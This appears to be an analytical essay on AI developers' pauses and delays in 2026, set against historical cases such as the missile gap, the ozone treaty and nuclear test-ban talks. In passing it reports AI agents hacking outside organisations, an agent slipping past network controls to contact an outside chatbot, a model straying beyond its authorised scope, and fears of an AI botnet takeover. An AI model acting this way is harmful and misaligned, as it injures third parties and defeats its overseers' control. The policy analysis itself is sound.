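The August figures for OpenAI come from its own post, *Path to Astra*. The company had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, but this did not necessarily slow its research overall. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025.

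Other companies then found similar problems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures in order. OpenAI announced its agents' attack on July 21. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed an incident on August 5. Google waited until September 18, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, to report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. So when the industry was debating in July whether the attack on Hugging Face was a freak event, the public did not know about the Gemini break-ins about two months earlier, which were evidence that it wasn't.

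Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused some work in response to its own findings. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Neither company presented its pause as a response to the other's, and both had broken systems to repair.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run slipped past network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. On September 28, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

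OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This was the plainest statement of strategic uncertainty by any developer in 2026. The uncertainty did not stop OpenAI from pausing in September, though it may have affected the decision about when to resume. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November post, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

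### What Amodei offered and who matched it

Amodei's September essay came out between OpenAI's two pauses. His two reasons for slowing, AI's growing role in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face, both concern the technology. He said he had not favoured a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about deception or loss of control, so developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He now thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

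New facts about AI did change the decision for Amodei, at least in principle. But the step Anthropic took alone was to admit embedded evaluators, which makes the company easier to observe without slowing it. Anthropic left limits on the rate of progress for companies to agree on together. Amodei argued that a coordinated approach would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

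Other companies responded in the same way. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Neither announced that he would slow his company down in response to Anthropic's call.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that even the pledge on evaluators was worth much. He points out that supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it, backed by the threat of heavy fines, and compares evaluators who depend on the company to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

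That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI called for shared international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which also listed building an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal.

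### Anthropic's November delay

The delay Anthropic announced on November 30 is the hardest to explain as time taken to fix a fault. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company planned to use the time to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improved.

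Anthropic decided to begin the delay without waiting for rivals, and said it would extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its own progress. Both points suggest that facts about safety determined its decisions. But Amodei described the delay in terms of competition, calling six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

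Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on the whole industry, four to six times as long. If a company trained a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research about 15% of the time. A 60-day wait would do so about two thirds of the time, and with a 90-day wait the company would almost always be working with the previous model.

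The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is the closest thing in the 2026 record to a measurement of how much rivals matter, but it has other possible causes. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment that may grow longer, and someone who asks Congress for 90 days may expect to get fewer. The gap also doesn't measure uncertainty about rivals. A law would change what rivals do as well as what Anthropic knows about them, so a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want the same law even if it had no doubt about what they would do.

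The cost of the delay is also uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays" and adds that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks and unconfirmed rumours that it had made a breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend. But if investors reward a short delay, rivals learn less from it about how much a company would sacrifice for a long one.

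Rivals did not follow Anthropic's example. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a site that republishes commentary, says that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on November 18. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's advance the day before Anthropic's announcement. Hassabis had said in January that he would advocate a pause if everyone joined. Because not everyone had joined, his company's conduct was consistent with his statement, but the statement did not constrain the company.

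OpenAI responded the same day by proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people, and require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and has begun to publish its own scores despite their commercial sensitivity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Publishing perplexity scores would show rivals how capable OpenAI's models are, but it would not answer the question OpenAI had raised about whether other laboratories follow comparable safety standards.

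Some critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". By contrast, AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that the plan would let the largest companies write the rules and would trust officials whom nobody had made trustworthy, according to Freedom Bunker.

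### Governments

Senior American officials showed little willingness to slow AI development. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Later that month the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Bessent expressed no uncertainty about China. Taken literally, his first remark still makes strategic uncertainty the obstacle to a pause, because learning that China would pause would remove his objection. His second remark makes that doubtful. If staying ahead matters more than everything else, Washington would have reason to continue even if China stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Qian's finding that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough supports this less hopeful interpretation.

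On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and commits companies to "self-police". Amodei notes that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Auditors could reduce uncertainty by telling the government, and perhaps rivals, what each company is doing, but the companies made no commitment about the speed of development.

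The White House announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI after Trump hosted Xi Jinping that month. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel deals with the danger of the technology, because if one country reports that an AI system has escaped control, the other learns that its own systems might too. The channel would not show whether either country had slowed down, which Bessent said he already knew. The two governments could therefore learn a good deal about the danger from it without getting closer to a joint slowdown.

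Others proposed ways for the government to act first. In July, Hassabis suggested a US-led watchdog modelled on the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests would later become a condition of selling any model in the United States, including foreign ones. This would delay releases without slowing development. The Decoder reported that Altman and his colleagues wanted an international body that could slow development itself.

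Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill in September. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. As described, the pause would end when Congress acts, whatever China does. In the terms of the worked game, the bill's sponsors place AI in the high-risk range, where doubt about the rival does not affect the decision. Bessent's remarks leave out the danger of the technology altogether. Better information about Beijing will not bring the administration and the two legislators together when they disagree that much about the danger.

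### What limited the slowdowns

In 2026, developers responded differently to evidence of misbehaviour and evidence of acceleration. After their own agents broke into other organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within weeks, without waiting for others. Developers mostly responded to evidence of acceleration by asking others to act. Anthropic published its figures on automated coding in June and asked for a global pause mechanism. OpenAI announced its AI research intern in September, then asked for international standards. Google said that AI was improving its own AI and kept releasing models. Only Anthropic's 14-day wait was aimed at acceleration, and it came after the company had passed its own threshold.

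One explanation is that a company suffers much of the harm from its own agents' misbehaviour. It has to repair its systems, answer to its victims and reassure its customers, so a short pause is in its interest whatever rivals do. Acceleration gives a company a competitive advantage, while much of the danger falls on everyone else. Gan's model, in which companies count only their own share of the danger, predicts the same difference. If this is right, company leaders who receive better measurements of acceleration would already have a private reason to carry on.

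Rivals' conduct seems to have limited how long and how much developers slowed down. Anthropic's February clause, Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial and the gap between his two waiting periods all suggest this, and OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious laboratories from being left behind. But knowing that a rival had slowed did not lead anyone to follow. When OpenAI publicly stopped training its most capable models in September, neither Anthropic nor Google announced a matching pause. If they had been waiting only for someone else to go first, this was a chance to follow, though a poor one, because OpenAI was repairing a fault, could restart whenever it chose and had no outside body confirming that it had stopped. The episode is therefore some evidence that news of a rival's pause is not enough to make others pause, but it doesn't show how they would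 respond to verified news of a long stop.

Doubt about the danger had less influence on the people who ran the companies, judging by what they wrote. Pachocki did not present the problem as an open question. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He wrote this in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned because he thought both Anthropic and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly. People who hold such views and stay have not been waiting for more evidence, though decision-makers in governments and boardrooms may well be. Short pauses also show that a company can change course when it learns new facts about its own systems, which is enough to make fundamental uncertainty the deciding factor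 in small decisions.

Most critics think the explanation is commercial gain. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the one federal bill Anthropic had supported did none of the things that Amodei's essay recommends. According to Common Dreams, that bill would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. As a test, Bullock proposed writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, but that its strategy of leading the field to raise safety standards also induces others to race.

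Neither kind of uncertainty easily explains the lobbying record. A company that kept going only because it doubted that its rivals would slow down too should welcome a law that binds them all equally. If it resists such a law, it may expect to win the race, dislike the particular bill or distrust the regulators. Only the first reason would mean that expected gain determines its decision. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to AI, so a government has its own reasons to dislike a slowdown even if every company accepted one.

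The cases are consistent with evidence about a company's own systems starting a short pause and competition ending it. They cannot show whether competition ends pauses because companies are unsure what rivals will do or because they want to beat them, since no developer has yet faced a rival that had verifiably stopped. The companies' statements are also hard to interpret because they may be self-serving, as a company that says it would slow down if others did shifts responsibility to them.

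The sample is also skewed, because outsiders can count only the pauses that companies announced. The two companies that announced the most, Anthropic and OpenAI, were also campaigning for rules. A company that delayed a model quietly or resumed work early would not appear in the table. The table also includes no Chinese developers, although Amodei and Bessent both gave the expected conduct of Chinese developers as the reason for not stopping.

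## Earlier cases where states learned about a hazard or about a rival

Developers in 2026 had to decide under fundamental and strategic uncertainty at once. In four earlier cases, governments became much surer about a hazard or a rival while another question stayed in doubt. Declassified records and official histories show what officials knew at the time and whether it changed their actions.

### The German bomb

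Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early work on an Allied one. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, that fear peaked within the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, in mid-1942, as American scientists became convinced that a bomb was feasible. The physicist Arthur Compton wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the other side was as capable as his own. The Germans knew about the same possibilities, but at about that time they decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

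The Americans became more afraid of their rival because their own laboratories were making progress. An AI developer whose research is accelerating may conclude that its competitors are speeding up too, with as little evidence as the Americans had.

The Allies only gradually became confident that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and saw no sign of industrial work on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while there were still real possibilities that it was wrong. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the country was probably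 in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

In November 1944, the Alsos mission, which followed the advancing troops to seize German nuclear documents and scientists, found papers in Strasbourg that seemed to show Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who wrote years later of "irrefutable documentary evidence" of this. He was less sure at the time, according to Wellerstein, and Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had seized the German material and personnel in spring 1945.

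American leaders had begun the project to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb, but work continued after there was no longer a race. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist there who left for that reason. The others tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan, which had no atomic bomb.

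Uncertainty about the rival decided whether Rotblat kept working on the bomb, but not whether the project continued. Groves's standard of proof explains part of this, since no intelligence report could prove that a secret programme did not exist. But the work continued even after Germany surrendered. By then the bomb was meant for the war with Japan, which might have kept the project going even if Groves had believed the British in 1943. A programme that begins as a race can gain other reasons to continue, and AI development already has one in its paying customers.

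### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon able to reach the United States, and in October it launched the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by claiming in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, recounts that American intelligence had little evidence. The Army and Navy predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 50 ICBMs in mid-1961, the Air Force predicted about 200, and the CIA's estimate fell in between. All the estimates were too high, and the Air Force, which gave the highest, stood to gain most from a large threat.

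Satellites supplied most of the missing information. The first fully successful mission of the Corona reconnaissance programme, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that only a very small number of ICBMs were operational. By September 21, US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), which reprints the declassified text. Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50. The United States already had 122 ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles, so it was ahead of the Soviet Union.

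At about the same time, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* set out a plan to increase the 122 missiles to 1,887 by 1967. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569. McNamara's programme would cost nearly $10 billion less than theirs over five years, or about a quarter less. Yearly spending on strategic forces would fall from $9.3 billion in fiscal 1962 to $4.1 billion in 1967, because the Pentagon had already ordered most of the weapons he thought it needed.

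The news about Soviet missiles explains little of this restraint. McNamara still assumed 25 to 50 Soviet launchers, and he argued mainly that extra missiles would destroy few extra targets. According to Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961), most of the advisers who reviewed the plan thought it exceeded what military needs could justify, particularly given the latest intelligence. Carl Kaysen, a critic of the plan on the White House staff, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he had thought the planned numbers were at least twice as high as they should have been. He would have bought 500 or 600 of the new Minuteman missiles instead of 1,000.

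Kennedy followed McNamara anyway. Kaysen attributed this partly to politics. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and the Air Force, which rejected the lower estimate, was demanding far more. Kaysen was recalling an argument he had lost 25 years earlier, but the 1961 memorandum supports his account of the disagreement. McNamara still recommended the larger number when he prepared the 1968 budget, proposing in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the country keep 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

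Satellites had shown what the Soviet Union had but not what it intended. The agencies that counted 10 to 25 launchers also believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred, and they expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963. That forecast was about right. A later estimate from the Office of the Historian puts the number operational in October 1963 at 105 to 120. A planner thinking about 1967 therefore had some reason to give less weight to the reassuring count from 1961.

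Better monitoring may still have limited the U.S. build-up. McNamara told Kennedy that if the Soviet Union built far more missiles than expected, the United States would find out in time to respond. New Minuteman missiles took about 26 months to deliver, and he was raising production capacity to more than 60 a month. Because he expected a warning, he didn't have to buy enough missiles for the worst case in advance, which made it easier to refuse the services' larger request.

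Knowing that the rival was weak also made it easier to imagine attacking it. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kaysen and a Pentagon official, Harry Rowen, sketched a limited first strike on Soviet missiles and bombers. It looked feasible partly because there were so few missile sites to hit. Kaysen stressed that neither man thought carrying it out was a good idea. That autumn Roswell Gilpatric, another senior Pentagon official, publicly declared American forces vastly superior, according to The American Prospect (1994). By then, Khrushchev's boasts had helped justify an American build-up much larger than his own.

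### Acting on the ozone layer before the science was settled

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Forecasts of the damage then swung widely. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) notes that by 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded that total ozone might even rise by 1%. Soon afterwards British scientists reported that about half the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, and no known chemical process could explain such a fast loss.

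*Reason* was criticising the campaign against CFCs, but Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, agrees about the uncertainty. He told the US Senate that the treaty imposed substantial short-term costs to protect against "speculative future dangers". On September 16, 1987, 24 states signed it, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Scientists did not generally accept that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole until 1988.

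The ozone signatories set a lower standard of proof than Groves, who would not relax until nobody could doubt that Germany had no bomb. According to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), the signatories accepted a duty to act against activities that "are likely to modify the ozone layer". How much evidence decision-makers demand, and for which choice, can matter as much as how much they have.

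Several conditions made up for the lack of certainty. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could measure and limit production at a few sources. The United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans, which showed that some uses had cheap alternatives, and the large producers could hope to sell substitutes for the rest. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and it could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

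The trade restrictions acted like the penalty in the worked game. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and its loss grew with each new member. The ratification rule protected the first countries to join, because their obligations did not begin until most of the market had joined. Neither measure required governments to know what others intended. In the laboratory experiments on thresholds, cooperation failed because one more contribution cost a player more than it was worth to her. Substitutes and trade restrictions changed that balance for governments without improving the science.

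After the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, new evidence led quickly to stronger action. A scientific assessment in 1989 found the protocol's limits inadequate. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Developing countries received more time and, later, money to make the change. *International Ozone Policies* (2012) credits the protocol with an innovative way to persuade them to join, and reports a sharp fall in the use and production of the chemicals.

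Of the four cases, this one best supports progress transparency, but the news took effect through an agreement whose trade restrictions already made free-riding expensive. Governments later agreed much more firmly about the science of climate change, yet the Kyoto Protocol, which lacked comparable restrictions, did not reduce global emissions.

### Test ban talks and the number of inspections

The main technical question in the talks on banning nuclear tests was whether either side could catch the other cheating. Fallout had made testing unpopular around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt, provided the West stopped too, and by November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped after a final rush of tests. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that the moratorium held for nearly three years without any agreed system of inspection.

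Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva that summer to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). New American data then cast doubt on the underground figure. The US delegation reported that the smallest explosion seismologists could distinguish from an earthquake was about twice as large as the Geneva experts had thought. It also warned that a country could muffle a test a hundredfold or more by setting it off in a huge cavity.

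According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, Soviet negotiators dismissed these findings as efforts to prevent an agreement, while Washington opponents of a ban treated them as proof that nobody could verify one. Burr and Montford say that the warning about earthquakes was mistaken. A measurement error had strengthened the case against a treaty during negotiations.

Seismometers could not always distinguish a small nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union argued about how many suspicious events a year inspectors could visit on Soviet territory.

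| Year | United States wanted | Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from November |
| 1962 | Down to 8 to 10 | None, then 2 or 3 late in the year |
| 1963 | 7, with Kennedy willing to consider 6 or 5 | 2 or 3, then none from July |

Twenty inspections would have covered a fifth of the unidentified seismic events in Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If a cheater hid five tests among 100 events and inspectors chose at random, 20 inspections would catch at least one test 68% of the time, seven would do so 31% of the time, and three 14%. Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events, so the real odds of detection would have been better, but the number of inspections still mattered to a government that wanted to deter cheating.

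Besides objecting to the number of inspections, Khrushchev said the West would use them for espionage. He had some grounds, because Eisenhower had hoped they would open Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspections meant to check compliance would also have revealed Soviet capabilities. The same problem makes China reluctant to give inspectors a full list of its chips.

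By 1963 the two sides were only a few inspections apart, and some participants thought five was a natural compromise. According to the National Academies' history, neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. Agreeing on a number might not have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and how many automatic seismic stations to place in each country. Some American opposition had nothing to do with detection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only energetic testing in all environments could preserve American superiority.

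In July 1963 negotiators took ten days or less to agree on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect those tests with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors on foreign soil. Underground tests remained legal as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. The treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but it did little to slow the arms race because the superpowers made underground testing routine.

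The end of the moratorium shows that prompt detection was not enough either. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced, to Washington's complete surprise, that it would resume testing, and it carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days. The United States responded with small underground tests in about two weeks but did not begin its own atmospheric series until the following spring. Although the world knew at once that testing had resumed, the Soviet Union gained a head start of several months. A developer that kept a training run ready throughout a pause could gain a similar head start.

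### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments could count missile launchers by satellite because launchers are large and stay in one place. Inspectors might count AI chips in a similar way, but photographs would not show a better algorithm or what a data centre is computing. In this respect AI resembles underground nuclear testing. If governments restricted only the training runs they could see, they might push developers towards research that governments could not see, just as the 1963 treaty moved nuclear testing underground.

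Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, and those producers depend on a few makers of advanced chips, so trade restrictions might work for AI too. But chemical companies could sell a substitute that did the same job without harming the ozone layer, while nobody has a substitute for more capable AI that would be as profitable without the danger.

Change was also slower in these cases. McNamara could rely on a warning because both sides needed years to build missiles, and the ozone treaty's members had two or three years between revisions. Quarterly reports would have been frequent enough for counting missiles, but they could arrive too late when AI companies are only a few months apart. The test ban talks lasted nearly five years, longer than many developers expect to need to automate AI research.

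The disasters also differ. A bomb or missile mainly threatened the other side, and its builder did not expect to lose control of it. The American decisions to keep building in 1944 and 1961 therefore resemble cases in the worked game's low-risk range, and they are weak evidence about what a government would do if it thought its own AI might destroy it.

In both cases, the Americans learned that the rival was weaker than they had feared, not that it was keeping an agreement to stop. The test moratorium came closer to that, but the two governments never agreed on inspections that could have shown whether small underground tests were continuing.
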